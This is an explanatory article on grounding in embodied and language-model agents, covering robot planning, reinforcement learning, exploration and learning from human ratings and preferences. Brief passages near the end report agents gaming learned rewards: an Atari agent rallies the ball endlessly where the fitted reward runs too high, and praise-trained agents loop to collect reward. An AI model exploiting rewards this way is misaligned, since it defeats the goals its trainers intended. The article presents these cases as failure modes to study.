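# How embodied agents and language-model agents learn about their environments from interaction and human feedback, and where this fails

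## What does it mean for an agent to be grounded in its environment?

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings, takes an action, and then observes the result. Some agents have bodies, such as a robot arm or a simulated figure in a virtual house. Others are large language models that work through software, issuing commands and reading the output. Both usually start a task without all the information they need. Their surroundings may contain objects that nobody mentioned, and the person who set the task may have left out something that seemed too obvious to say. An agent can fill these gaps by acting and watching what happens, by learning from people's ratings and corrections, or by asking. Much of the research on how agents do this uses the term "grounding", which has two senses in different fields.

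*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that illustrates most of the difficulties. A person tells a kitchen robot to place the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The person means the plastic one but hasn't said so, and the metal one could damage the microwave or start a fire.

Some of what the robot needs can come from training. A model trained on a great deal of text has almost certainly learned that metal doesn't belong in a microwave and that people heat food in bowls, but these facts aren't specific to this kitchen. The robot can see for itself that there are two bowls and that the microwave door is shut. If it turns the plastic bowl over, it may also find a mark rating it for heating. Only the person knows which bowl they meant, or whether they want food warmed or just the counter cleared. The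 robot can use general knowledge and observation to guess what the person wants, but it can't be sure. General knowledge makes the plastic bowl the better guess, but soup in the metal bowl would make it a worse one, since the person may want that soup heated and not have thought about the container.

### Tying words to things

One sense of grounding comes from Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), which considers computer programs that handle symbols purely by their shape, following explicit rules. People can interpret the symbols as being about horses or bowls, but that interpretation is in people's heads, and Harnad asked how it could belong to the program itself. He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Someone who already speaks another language might just manage it, as cryptologists have with ancient scripts, by drawing on that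 language and on experience of the world. Someone with no first language could only go from one meaningless string to the strings that define it, without ever learning what any of them meant.

Harnad thought that treating a camera as the fix badly underrated the problem, because most of what needs explaining is how a system picks out the things its words refer to. In his proposal, the system first keeps analogue copies of its sensory input, which let it tell two things apart and judge how alike they are. It then extracts the features that reliably separate one category from others it might be confused with, and uses them to name things. Finally, it can combine these names into descriptions and learn new words from them. In the kitchen, the robot has to see that the two bowls differ, recognise each as a bowl and not a saucepan, and work out from a description what a microwave-safe bowl is.

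For a robot, grounding must also cover verbs and plans. It means connecting words and plans to the objects, actions and consequences they refer to in a particular environment. For example, the robot has to turn "place in" into a movement that leaves the bowl inside and the door able to close.

Researchers disagree about whether a model can get any of this from text alone. Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that it can't. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers use them to communicate, and text supplies only the expressions. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps a cable between two islands and learns to predict the messages of the two castaways. It can pass for one of them in small talk, but when the other is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus doesn't know what a stick is. Coelho Mollo and Millière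 (2023) reply in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that text reflects the world because the people who wrote it were dealing with the world. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can refer to it because others have told them about it. On their account, a model also needs a standard by which its output can be wrong about the world, and they think fine-tuning on human judgements of truthfulness can supply one. Harnad, unpersuaded, accepts in his 2023 blog post *Vector Grounding?* that most words can get their meaning through other words, but holds that a core of about 1,000 must rest on an ability to recognise and handle the things they refer to. He thinks a language model that was also a robot might acquire that ability. Rhee (2026) takes a middle position in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, arguing that models may inherit a derivative kind of reference from human practice without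 understanding as humans do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

Text-only models used on their own are also becoming rarer. In a later post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière remark that models have become more multimodal since 2023 and are more often part of tool-using systems. But whether or not a model's words refer to things in the world, it still has to work out which bowl the person at the kitchen counter had in mind. Even if its word "bowl" refers to bowls in the fullest sense, the model can't tell from that which one the person meant.

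### Agreeing on what someone meant

People who study conversation use "grounding" for the work of closing that gap. Common ground is what two parties to a conversation both know and know that they share. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe grounding as the joint process of adding to it. In one recorded exchange they discuss, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She queries the last few words, he confirms them, and she answers no. Clark and Brennan argue that Alan hadn't succeeded in asking anything until Barbara showed that she had understood. A contribution therefore requires one person to present something and the other to accept it by giving evidence that they understood.

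A listener can fail at several levels. Barbara might not have noticed that Alan spoke, or noticed without catching the words, or caught the words without grasping what he meant. A robot with a good speech recogniser can catch the words "the bowl", but it may well not grasp what the speaker meant by them. Clark and Brennan also observe that people look for positive signs of understanding, such as a nod, a reply that fits, or continued attention, rather than settling for an absence of complaints. If a robot reaches slowly for the plastic bowl, the person can see which bowl it has chosen and interrupt. Saying "OK" is also a sign, but it doesn't show which bowl the robot has chosen.

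Research on conversation suggests that it is unfair to blame the person for a sloppy order. Speakers try to keep down the total effort on both sides, and a short phrase that the listener can query often takes less effort than a perfect one. *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) found that speakers prefer to offer a simple noun phrase, which the listener accepts by letting the conversation move on. If the phrase doesn't work, they repair, expand or replace it together until both are satisfied. So "the bowl" is a normal first attempt, and what's missing is a partner who can query it or help repair it. How precise the phrase must be depends on what is at stake, since Clark and Brennan ask only for understanding "sufficient for current purposes". If the counter held two identical plastic bowls, for example, "the bowl" would be enough.

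Current AI systems have tendencies that make it harder to maintain common ground with people. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) lists several from earlier research, including treating each exchange as a single turn, giving overly long answers, and leaving the person to do most of the work of staying aligned.

An agent can be grounded in either of these two senses without the other. A robot with flawless perception can label both bowls correctly, know what each is made of and be able to pick up either, and still not know which one the person wants. Another robot might ask, hear "the plastic one", repeat this back and get a yes, which gives it and the person common ground. But if its vision system then mistakes a metal bowl that someone has painted white for the plastic one, the robot will put the metal bowl in the microwave, and more conversation of the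 same kind wouldn't have prevented this. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a related point about why speakers need both. Two people can connect the same word to the world differently because they perceive and know different things, so they have to negotiate a shared connection, but talk alone can't connect the word to the world in the first place.

### The agent and its loop

An embodied agent perceives and acts through a physical or simulated body. A language-model agent is a large language model that acts in a loop by calling tools or issuing commands and reading the results. Its environment may be a file system or a bank account, both of which Bender and Koller include among the things people's intentions can be about. If an agent is told to "delete the old backup" and the disk holds two old backups, it has to work out which one the user means, as in the bowl problem.

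The categories overlap. In Ren and colleagues' robot, a language model proposes possible next steps in text, and a separate low-level module turns the chosen step into movement. A vision-language-action model (VLA) instead maps camera images and a written instruction directly to robot actions. Engineers don't have to write the steps in between, but "plastic bowl" and "metal bowl" may never appear as options that a person could read and object to.

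All of these agents fit one formalism, the partially observable Markov decision process. At time *t* the environment is in some state *sₜ*, which includes everything relevant, such as where the bowls are, what they are made of, and whether the microwave works. The agent takes an action *aₜ* and the environment moves to a new state *sₜ₊₁*. "Markov" means that the new state depends only on the previous state, the action, and chance. The agent receives only an observation *oₜ* of part of the state, such as a camera image or the output of a command. The agent's policy is the rule, usually learned, that picks the next action based on the instruction and everything observed so far.

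Ren and colleagues describe a scenario as an environment, an instruction and a goal that the instruction only partly reveals. Some facts about the kitchen and what the person wants are therefore both hidden from the robot, and different observations bear on each. Suppose the robot puts 70% on the plastic bowl being the intended one and 30% on the metal. Photographing the bowls again doesn't change these probabilities, because the picture would look the same whichever bowl the person meant. But the person's glance can change them. Say that people in this situation look at the bowl they mean 80% of the time and at the other one 20% of the time, and this person looks at the metal one. The weight on plastic becomes 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and the weight on metal 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, which puts metal at 0.24 / 0.38, or about 63%. The robot now leans towards the dangerous bowl even though its reasoning is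 sound, so asking the person which bowl they mean starts to look worthwhile.

Formally, when an agent asks a person a question, the question is an action and the answer is the observation that follows it. Other human feedback enters the same loop, such as a rating of what the robot did, a correction while it moves, or a person taking over the controls. Some feedback changes only what the agent believes about the current task, while some changes its policy and therefore how it behaves later in other places.

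### Three kinds of not knowing

Researchers don't use consistent terms for what an agent doesn't know. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction* (Sun, Weber and colleagues, 2026) documents how they use the three terms in its title interchangeably, and proposes fixed definitions. Uncertainty is incomplete knowledge, as when someone sends a robot to fetch a toy car from under a table and the car is out of view. Ambiguity means that an expression has two or more readings, as with "the apple" when there are several apples. Vagueness means that a word's meaning has no sharp boundary, as with "thoroughly" in "clean the table thoroughly."

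Those definitions group problems by their source, but grouping them by what would fix them is more useful for deciding what the robot should do next.

An ambiguous instruction leaves open what the person wants, such as which bowl they mean. Vague words such as "thoroughly" also make an instruction ambiguous, because the person has to say how clean is clean enough. Context sometimes makes the meaning clear, but when it doesn't, the agent can't find out by inspecting the kitchen.

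When the robot doesn't know a fact about its environment, it could find out by looking or trying. If it can't tell whether the grey bowl is metal, it can move closer or lift it. For the toy car, Sun and colleagues say the robot should move to where it can see. Asking the person would also work, but it uses up their patience on something the robot could have settled alone.

Inability means that the instruction is clear and the robot has the facts it needs, but it still can't do the task. For example, the bowl may be too wide for its gripper, or the microwave door may need more force than its arm can apply. Sun and colleagues mention a robot that may be unable to clean a very messy area, and they classify this as uncertainty. That seems to me a poor fit, because a robot that knows it can't open the door has nothing left to find out. It needs to hand the job over or propose another way to do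 it.

[Correction to the paragraph above: the sentence beginning "That seems" should read "That is a poor fit, because a robot that knows it can't open the door has nothing left to find out."]

In practice the three overlap. A robot may not know whether it can grip a wet plastic bowl until it tries, so its own ability is one more unknown fact. All three can also leave a planner with low confidence in every option, and the wrong remedy wastes effort or does harm. For example, asking "which bowl?" doesn't help with a jammed door. Engineers can build robots that ask when they are uncertain, as Ren and colleagues did, but a question only helps if the person has the missing information.

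### Open and unfamiliar environments

An environment is open when nobody can list in advance the objects, events and requests that an agent will encounter in it. A home kitchen is open, because people buy new things, move them around and think up new errands. A factory cell with twelve known parts and one task is closed, or nearly so. Ren and colleagues' robot makes a small allowance for openness. After the language model proposes four possible next steps, the system always adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", because the right action may not be among the four.

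An environment is unfamiliar to an agent when it differs from the situations in which the agent was trained, or in which engineers checked its confidence against its results. Researchers call this difference distribution shift. The factory cell is closed, but it would be unfamiliar to a robot that had only worked in kitchens. A home kitchen remains an open environment even after a robot has worked there for a year.

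Researchers also have formal accounts of novelty, which is a narrower concept. A novelty is a change that falsifies something the agent had learned or assumed. Suppose the robot has learned that shiny bowls are metal and dull ones are plastic, and the household then buys a plastic bowl with a chrome finish and a metal one with a matt coating. The instruction is the same and the robot's camera works as well as before, but the robot will now put the wrong bowl in the microwave, and it may be no less confident in its choice.

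## What can an agent find out without asking anyone?

A robot that lifts a chrome-finished bowl may find that it is too light to be metal. Every action gives an agent information like this, such as whether a grip held or a program ran. The agent can learn from it without asking anyone, although people were involved in most of the experiments.

### Scoring actions by whether they will work

Language models know a good deal about housework but not what a particular robot can do at a particular moment. Asked for help with a spilled drink, a model may suggest a vacuum cleaner in a kitchen that has none. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, tackled this with a system called SayCan, which restricts the model to a fixed list of skills. Each skill is a short behaviour the robot has already learned, with a description such as "pick up the sponge", and SayCan scores it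 like this:

score = *p*(the skill is the right next step, given the instruction) × *p*(the skill succeeds, given the current state)

The language model gives the probability that a skill is the right next step, and a value function, which is a learned estimate of future reward, gives the probability that the robot will complete it. In training, the robot earned a reward of 1 for completing a skill and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward is roughly the chance of completing it. Each skill's score is the product of the two probabilities, which makes sense if a skill that fails makes no progress. The robot carries out the highest-scoring skill, adds its description to the text the language model reads, and scores every skill again, repeating this until "done" has the highest score.

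Suppose someone asks the robot for an apple when there isn't one in the room. The language model might give 0.6 to "pick up the apple" and 0.3 to "find an apple". For picking things up, Ahn and colleagues rescaled the value function so that a raw value of 0.2 or less counts as 0 and 0.5 or more counts as 1. If the raw value is 0.23, the chance of success is (0.23 − 0.2) / 0.3 = 0.1. If finding an apple has a 0.9 chance, picking up scores 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and finding scores 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. Finding now ranks first, so the robot goes to the apple. It doesn't have to search, because the researchers had told it where objects were. With the apple in front of it, the raw value for picking up might rise to 0.47, which rescales to 0.9, and picking it up can now score highest.

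Ahn and colleagues gave the robot 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. It chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of them and carried out 74% successfully. Without the value functions, the share of correct plans fell to 67%. The difference was largest on 11 instructions that depended on the state of the robot or the room, such as when the robot was already holding the can it had been told to move. SayCan planned 64% of those correctly, compared with 18% for the language model alone. In a real office kitchen, SayCan still planned 81% of the instructions correctly but completed only 60%, so most of the drop came from carrying out the skills rather than from planning.

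However, the value function is a forecast based on earlier practice and can be wrong. If the robot drops the can, the language model's input text still lists "pick up the can" as a completed step. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that SayCan can't easily react when a skill fails despite a high score.

### Feeding results back into the plan

In *Inner Monologue*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022) dealt with this by adding the outcome of each step to the language model's prompt. One component reports whether the last skill succeeded, and another lists the objects in view. The model then continues the plan, and may repeat a step or choose a different one. Its weights don't change, so the information is lost when the task ends.

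In 120 kitchen trials, SayCan completed 30.8% of tasks. Success reports raised this to 48.7%, and adding object lists raised it to 60.4%. SayCan did much worse than its earlier 74% partly because people deliberately interfered in some trials to make skills fail. In the trials with interference, on tasks that combined moving around with handling objects, SayCan completed none and the version with both kinds of feedback completed 75%.

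People also supplied the object lists in the kitchen, so the robot wasn't finding everything out for itself. A second experiment, with a robot arm at a table, used an automatic object recogniser instead. When the robot looked at the table once and then followed its plan, it succeeded 20% of the time. Updating the object list after every step raised this to 45%, success reports alone raised it to 40%, and the two together raised it to 90%. The updated lists let the plan include objects that had been hidden at the start, and the success reports let the robot retry a failed grip. Each task had only ten runs, but the difference is large.

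Feedback can mislead the planner too. A false report of failure makes the robot repeat a step it has already done, and a false report of success makes the planner continue as if a failed step had worked. Huang and colleagues also saw the language model ignore correct feedback and propose skills involving objects that weren't there.

A report of failure doesn't explain the failure, either. In one demonstration, the robot had to put any two blocks in a bowl, and the researchers had made the purple block too heavy to lift. After the attempt failed, the system proposed finding a lighter block only when it was given the hint that the purple one was too heavy. If it had been told only that the attempt had failed, it might well have kept trying, which would have been sensible if its grip had slipped.

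### Training on consequences

To make lessons last beyond one task, engineers can use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy by trial and error to increase the reward it earns. *Foundation Models for Decision Making* (Yang, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) defines the quantity to be increased as *J*(π) = E[Σ γᵗ *r*ₜ], where π is the policy, *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

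*Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Carta, Romac and colleagues, 2023) applied this to Flan-T5, a language model with 780 million parameters. The method, GLAM, places the model in a grid of rooms that it perceives only through sentences, for example that a red ball is two steps ahead. It has six commands, including "turn left" and "pick up". At each step the model computes the probability of each command's words as a continuation of the text, and the agent draws a command according to those probabilities. If it reaches the goal in *N* of the *H* steps permitted, it earns a reward of 1 − 0.9*N*/*H*, so finishing in 20 steps with a limit of 100 earns 0.82. If it doesn't reach the goal, it earns nothing. Training then makes commands that led to higher rewards more probable.

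The model succeeded on 80% of tasks after 250,000 steps and on 90% after about 600,000. A network with the same design but no language training was still below 20% after 1.5 million steps. So knowledge from text made learning from the environment much faster, even though the text was not about this grid.

Carta and colleagues also compared trial and error with imitation. They trained the same model to copy 400,000 moves by a scripted program that always succeeds. This model succeeded 73% of the time (± 7 points) at walking to an object, while a model trained on 400,000 steps of its own trial and error reached 82%. A likely reason is that the program's moves included no examples of recovering from a mistake.

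The model learned what particular English commands did in the grid, but this mostly didn't extend to other words with the same meaning. Unfamiliar nouns for objects made no difference, and made-up names such as "faze dax" cut its success rate by only 13%. But when the researchers reworded the commands, for example replacing "go forward" with "move ahead", the success rate fell by 87%, to 12%. Flan-T5 had seen French in its original training and could translate simple sentences, but when the researchers translated a simple walking task into French, the model succeeded only 2% of the time, compared with 30% for an agent choosing at random.

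### When practice narrows what an agent tries

Reinforcement learning depends on the agent sometimes succeeding by chance. In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when the environment is unfamiliar to the model. They used three puzzles: Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets; FrozenLake, in which the player crosses slippery ice without falling into holes; and four-by-four Sudoku. For comparison, they used ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in ordinary English, and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

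They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity, which is calculated from the probabilities a language model gives to each successive piece of a text, called a token:

perplexity = exp(−average of log *p*(token | the tokens before it))

A perplexity of 7 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among seven equally likely tokens. Each square of a Sokoban board can hold seven different things, so random guessing would give a perplexity of 7. A small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, scored 164 on Sokoban. It scored 187 on FrozenLake, where guessing would give 6, and 15.5 on Sudoku, where guessing would give 5. On the household and shopping text it scored about 6 and 12, even though that text draws on a whole vocabulary. The comparison with guessing is loose, because a token needn't correspond to one square. Chen and colleagues treat perplexity as a sign of how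 familiar the text is to the model, which is different from how hard the game is.

They then trained the model by reinforcement learning and measured how often it solved a puzzle in a single try and how often at least one of eight tries succeeded. The table gives both percentages in that order.

| Training of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3 / 47.3 | 17.2 / 49.2 | 1.6 / 11.3 |
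| Reinforcement learning | 25.6 / 34.0 | 22.1 / 30.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| The same, with coordinates added to the board | 52.7 / 53.9 | 27.6 / 34.8 | 39.1 / 72.3 |
| Model of the environment first, then reinforcement learning with coordinates | 59.8 / 69.5 | 70.9 / 75.0 | 59.6 / 94.9 |

On Sokoban and FrozenLake, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the success rate of a single try but lowered the chance that at least one of eight tries would succeed. This could happen because the tries became more alike. If every try at Sokoban had an independent 25.6% chance of success, at least one of eight would succeed about 91% of the time. The measured figure was 34%, so the trained model must have failed all eight tries on most puzzles. Reinforcement learning makes behavior that has earned a reward more probable and all other behavior less so. A model that represents the board poorly succeeds in only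 a few ways, and training concentrates on those. In the household and shopping environments, both measures rose.

Chen and colleagues call the pattern "exploration collapse", but it didn't appear in every case. On FrozenLake, eight-try success fell for all four small models they trained. On Sokoban, it fell clearly only for the model in the table, barely changed for another, and rose for the other two.

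Their remedy is to teach the model how the environment behaves before rewarding it for winning. The model first plays the game, and before each move it writes down the current state of the board and the state it expects to follow. The researchers replace both descriptions with the true states from the simulator and train the model on the corrected record. Reinforcement learning begins after this training. They also add the coordinates of the player, boxes and targets to the text of the board, which lowered the perplexity of Sokoban from 164 to about 20.

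As the table shows, coordinates account for most of the improvement in single tries on Sokoban, while learning to predict mainly improves success over eight tries. On FrozenLake, most of the improvement comes from learning to predict, and coordinates add little. Learning to predict didn't make the model a better player by itself. Immediately after that stage, it solved 8.3% of Sokoban puzzles in one try, about half its original rate, and it overtook the other versions only after reinforcement learning. Its predictions of the next state were also still often wrong, with accuracy rising from 32% at first to about 47% late in training.

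It also explored less, as measured by the number of distinct states it visited. On Sokoban, that number fell from 40 to 25, but the share of visited states that lay on a route to success rose from 12.5% to 48%.

The remedy is hard to use outside a simulator because it needs the true state of the environment, which a robot in a kitchen, for example, doesn't have. When Chen and colleagues trained the model on its own uncorrected descriptions, it reached only 39.2% on Sokoban, well below its score with coordinates alone. A model trained on Sokoban also did slightly worse on FrozenLake than one with no training at all. These results come from single runs with models of at most 3 billion parameters, so they don't establish how much larger models behave. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games whose rules the player has to discover, tests larger models.

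### Working out an unfamiliar robot

Larger models can already find out a lot about real equipment. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an August 2025 experiment in which eight of the company's researchers, none of them roboticists, tried to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. They worked in two teams of four, and only one team could use the language model Claude. The researchers spent much of the day connecting to the robot, because there were several ways to do it and some of the advice online was wrong. The team without Claude gave up too early on the easiest method and eventually needed a hint from the organisers. Claude Opus 4.1, which the other team used, couldn't do the tasks alone and also got stuck on the connection.

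*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, June 2026) reports a second phase in which Claude Opus 4.7 worked without human help, except that a researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first prompt, approved commands, and told the model when to start the next task. The model had to connect to the robot's camera and its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. It then had to write a program for steering the robot by hand, track the robot's position, detect the ball, and finally get the robot to retrieve the ball by itself.

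Opus 4.7 completed everything except the retrieval in all three trials, taking 12 minutes and 7 seconds on average. The team with Claude needed 264 minutes for the same five tasks. On the four tasks that both human teams finished, Opus 4.7 took about 9 and a half minutes, the team with Claude 181 minutes, and the team without it 361. Opus 4.7 also wrote about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude. The comparison involves one kind of robot and two small groups of beginners, and Anthropic was testing its own product, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to chance. Less than a year earlier, the company's best model couldn't get past the first step.

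It is harder to say how much of this the model learned from the robot. Much of the code worked the first time, which suggests that the model already had much of the necessary knowledge about such hardware and used the robot's responses mainly to confirm it. Prior knowledge didn't always help, since the model chose an outdated method for detecting the ball and had to work around its shortcomings.

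Opus 4.7 could position the robot behind the ball to knock it homewards, but couldn't control the ball well enough to bring it back. People steering the robot by hand had managed this after some practice, by watching where each nudge sent the ball and adjusting the next one. Neither human team had managed to program the robot to do it, though a researcher with more robotics experience later did. Ilie and colleagues think it very likely that current Claude models could too, given more time and supporting software. The feedback probably made fetching harder than connecting to the camera. The ball responds slightly differently to every push, and the robot has to correct its course while the ball is still moving, whereas a camera connection either delivers pictures or doesn't, and trying again takes seconds.

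Trying things out on real equipment can also do damage. In the first phase, the team with Claude told their robot to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds, when the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off before it hit anyone. An agent can find out a distance like this for itself, but measuring it before moving is better than discovering it through a collision.

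### What only people can supply

The robot can't learn by handling the two bowls on the kitchen counter which one the person meant. SayCan, for example, multiplies a language model's score for each action by the robot's chance of success. Suppose the language model gives 0.7 to picking up the plastic bowl and 0.3 to the metal one. If the robot has a 0.9 chance of gripping either, the combined scores are 0.63 and 0.27, and the robot has learned nothing about what the person wants. If the plastic bowl is wet and the chance of gripping it drops to 0.3, its combined score falls to 0.21. The robot then picks up the dangerous metal bowl, even though slipperiness has no bearing on which bowl the person meant.

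Training by reward doesn't avoid this, because somebody has to decide what earns the reward. In GLAM, programmers wrote the goal into the environment. For SayCan's skills, people watched videos of the robot and voted on whether it had done as instructed. An agent can observe from its environment that the bowl is now in the microwave, but whether that is good depends on what the person wanted. Huang and colleagues let their planner ask questions during a task. They noted that a vision model could answer questions about the scene, but they relied on a person to answer those about the user's preferences.

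A robot can discover that a drawer opens, and a language-model agent can discover that a command deletes a file, but neither result shows that the owner would allow it. A lock or an error message is some evidence that an action is forbidden, but its absence is only weak evidence that the action is allowed, since people leave many things unlocked that they don't want others to touch. The agent can sometimes read written rules, or infer what someone likes from their past behaviour. When looking and asking would both work, it can compare the drawbacks of each. But some facts leave no trace in the environment. A robot could inspect every container in the fridge and still not know that tonight's guest is allergic to nuts, if only the host has been told.

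## What do agents learn from people's ratings?

A person can teach a robot some of what they know, such as a guest's allergy or which bowl they meant, by watching it and pressing a button for "good" or "bad". Each rating carries little information, since the robot can't tell from "bad" whether it took the wrong bowl or handled the right one too roughly. But anyone who can judge the result can give a rating, including people who couldn't program the robot or do the task themselves. Methods for learning from ratings differ mainly in their assumptions about what a rating means.

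### Praise that fades

The simplest assumption is that a rating is a fixed score for an action in a given situation. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) uses this assumption in a method called TAMER, which learns a function *Ĥ*(*s*, *a*) that predicts the rating a person would give to action *a* in situation *s*. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted rating. Unlike GLAM, TAMER doesn't add up future rewards, because the person has presumably already considered where the action leads. People need at least a fifth of a second to react, so in fast tasks TAMER spreads each rating over the actions just before it. When the person gives no rating, TAMER doesn't update its predictions, since the person may have stopped watching.

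In Tetris, agents trained with human ratings improved much sooner than agents that practised alone, but their performance levelled off far lower. Nine people trained TAMER agents by pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines per game. With the best methods, agents that practised alone eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but they needed thousands of games to do so and learned nothing in the first 500.

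Knox and Stone suspected that trainers expect more as an agent improves, but they didn't test this. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested it in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) by asking online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green squares. The workers rated each step from −50 to 50. For two rounds the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the third round every dog took the same safe but roundabout route. People who had watched the bad dog rated its first step 9.8 on average, compared with −18.3 from those who had watched the passable dog and −10.8 from those who had watched the good one.

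Their method, COACH, therefore treats a rating as an estimate of the action's advantage:

*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)

*Q* is the total future reward expected after the agent takes action *a*, and *V* is the total expected from its current behaviour. COACH changes the policy directly, without storing a predicted rating. It makes an action more probable after a positive rating and less probable after a negative one.

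Suppose a robot can leave the bowl on the counter (worth 0 to the person), push it to the edge of the microwave (worth 2) or put it inside (worth 4). At first it nearly always leaves the bowl, so *V* is about 0. A person who rates by advantage gives +2 for the edge and +4 for inside, and TAMER learns to predict these ratings. Later the robot puts the bowl inside three times out of four and otherwise stops at the edge. *V* is now 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 = 3.5, so putting the bowl inside gets a rating of only 4 − 3.5 = +0.5. If TAMER moves its prediction halfway towards each new rating, the prediction for inside falls from 4 to 2.25 and then to about 1.4. The prediction for the edge is still 2, so after two positive ratings for putting the bowl inside, the robot switches to the worse action. The person can correct this with negative ratings, but they are then reteaching something the robot had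 already learned.

In COACH, a rating of +0.5 still makes an action more likely. In a simple policy that turns a score for each action into a probability, with a learning rate of 1, one such rating raises the chance of putting the bowl inside from 75% to about 79%. Stopping at the edge now gets a rating of 2 − 3.5 = −1.5, which makes it less likely. As the robot gets close to perfect, the ratings approach zero and the policy stops changing, so the person can stop giving ratings.

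MacGlashan and colleagues produced the same fault on a real wheeled robot. Using TAMER, they gave it many rapid rewards for staying still when it saw a ball, then trained it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still, but a single, weaker reward for doing so made it drive forward. The robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes, and three of them with TAMER. However, the trainer was one of the researchers and knew what sort of feedback suited COACH.

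COACH ignores the discount on later rewards, so it can settle on a policy that gives those rewards too much weight. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) pointed out this flaw and proved that a corrected version converges whether people rate the immediate reward, the correctness of an action or its advantage. The proof assumes that people rate consistently, and the corrected version may reach only a local optimum.

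### Choosing between two clips

People don't need a stable scale if they only have to say which of two attempts is better. In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used such comparisons to train simulated robots and players of Atari games, with people judging less than 1% of the agents' interactions. The usual model of these choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

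*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(*G*(A) − *G*(B))))

*G* is the total reward in a clip, and β is how reliably the person picks the clip with the higher *G*. With β = 1, the person picks that clip about 73% of the time when its *G* is higher by 1, and about 95% of the time when it is higher by 3.

Nobody knows *G* in advance, so the system estimates it from people's choices. A neural network assigns a reward to each moment, and training adjusts the network to make those choices as probable as possible under the formula. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to collect more of the reward the network assigns. People compare new clips from the improved policy, and the cycle repeats. The choices depend only on differences in *G*, so they can't show whether every clip should score ten points higher. This doesn't matter, because adding the same amount to every clip leaves the best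 policy unchanged.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. These took one person less than an hour, while the robot practiced for about 70 simulated hours. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, but it produced a clumsier flip.

The fitted reward is only reliable for behaviour like that in the clips. DeepMind (2017) reported that when people stopped giving feedback early in training, the agent kept exploring and reached situations nobody had judged, where the fitted reward was sometimes too high. In one ball game, the agent learned to hit the ball back and forth indefinitely instead of trying to win the point.

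Researchers are still extending learning from comparisons to robots. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) proposes that a robot should detect which features of a task the person's teaching has left open, such as how close it may carry a cup to a laptop, and direct the person's attention to those features when it asks for a comparison. *OHP-RL* (2026) treats a person's intervention while a robot is working as a preference too.

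### Marking moments in a playroom

Two clips are easy to compare if they start from the same position, but it is harder to compare two five-minute conversations about different tasks in different rooms. Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) faced this problem at DeepMind with agents in a simulated 3D playroom, where one player sets tasks or asks questions and the other responds. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they addressed it by comparing moments within a single episode.

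The agent first learned by imitating people in the responding role. People then gave it instructions they chose themselves, and raters watched recordings and marked the moments when it moved towards or away from the goal. If the instruction was to put a tissue roll in the bathtub, for instance, raters gave a positive mark for picking up the roll and a negative mark for dropping it on the floor. They made about 5.1 million marks on about 365,000 episodes.

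A network learned to estimate a utility *U* for everything up to a given moment, using the Bradley-Terry formula with two moments in place of two clips. A positive mark between them meant that the rater preferred the later one. The reward for each step was then the change in utility:

*rₜ* = *U*(*xₜ₊₁*) − *U*(*xₜ*)

Suppose *U* is 1.0 at the start, rises to 1.8 when the agent picks up the roll and returns to 1.0 when the agent drops it. The reward is +0.8 for picking up the roll and −0.8 for dropping it, so an agent that repeats the two steps gains nothing, as long as the estimate returns to 1.0 each time. By contrast, agents that treat praise as ordinary reward often find loops that let them collect it repeatedly, as MacGlashan and colleagues note.

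In live tests, people judged 89% of the resulting agent's interactions successful, about 93% of the rate for human players in the same role. The agent did significantly better than one trained by imitation alone. For comparison, the researchers trained another agent with rewards programmed for six simple tasks. It did well on those tasks but poorly on instructions from people, who phrase requests in far more ways than a programmer can anticipate.

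They also tested whether the process could be repeated, using only the task of building towers. After a first round with 55,000 episodes and a second with 66,000 more, the agent scored higher than people did. Gains were smaller for answering questions than for moving objects.

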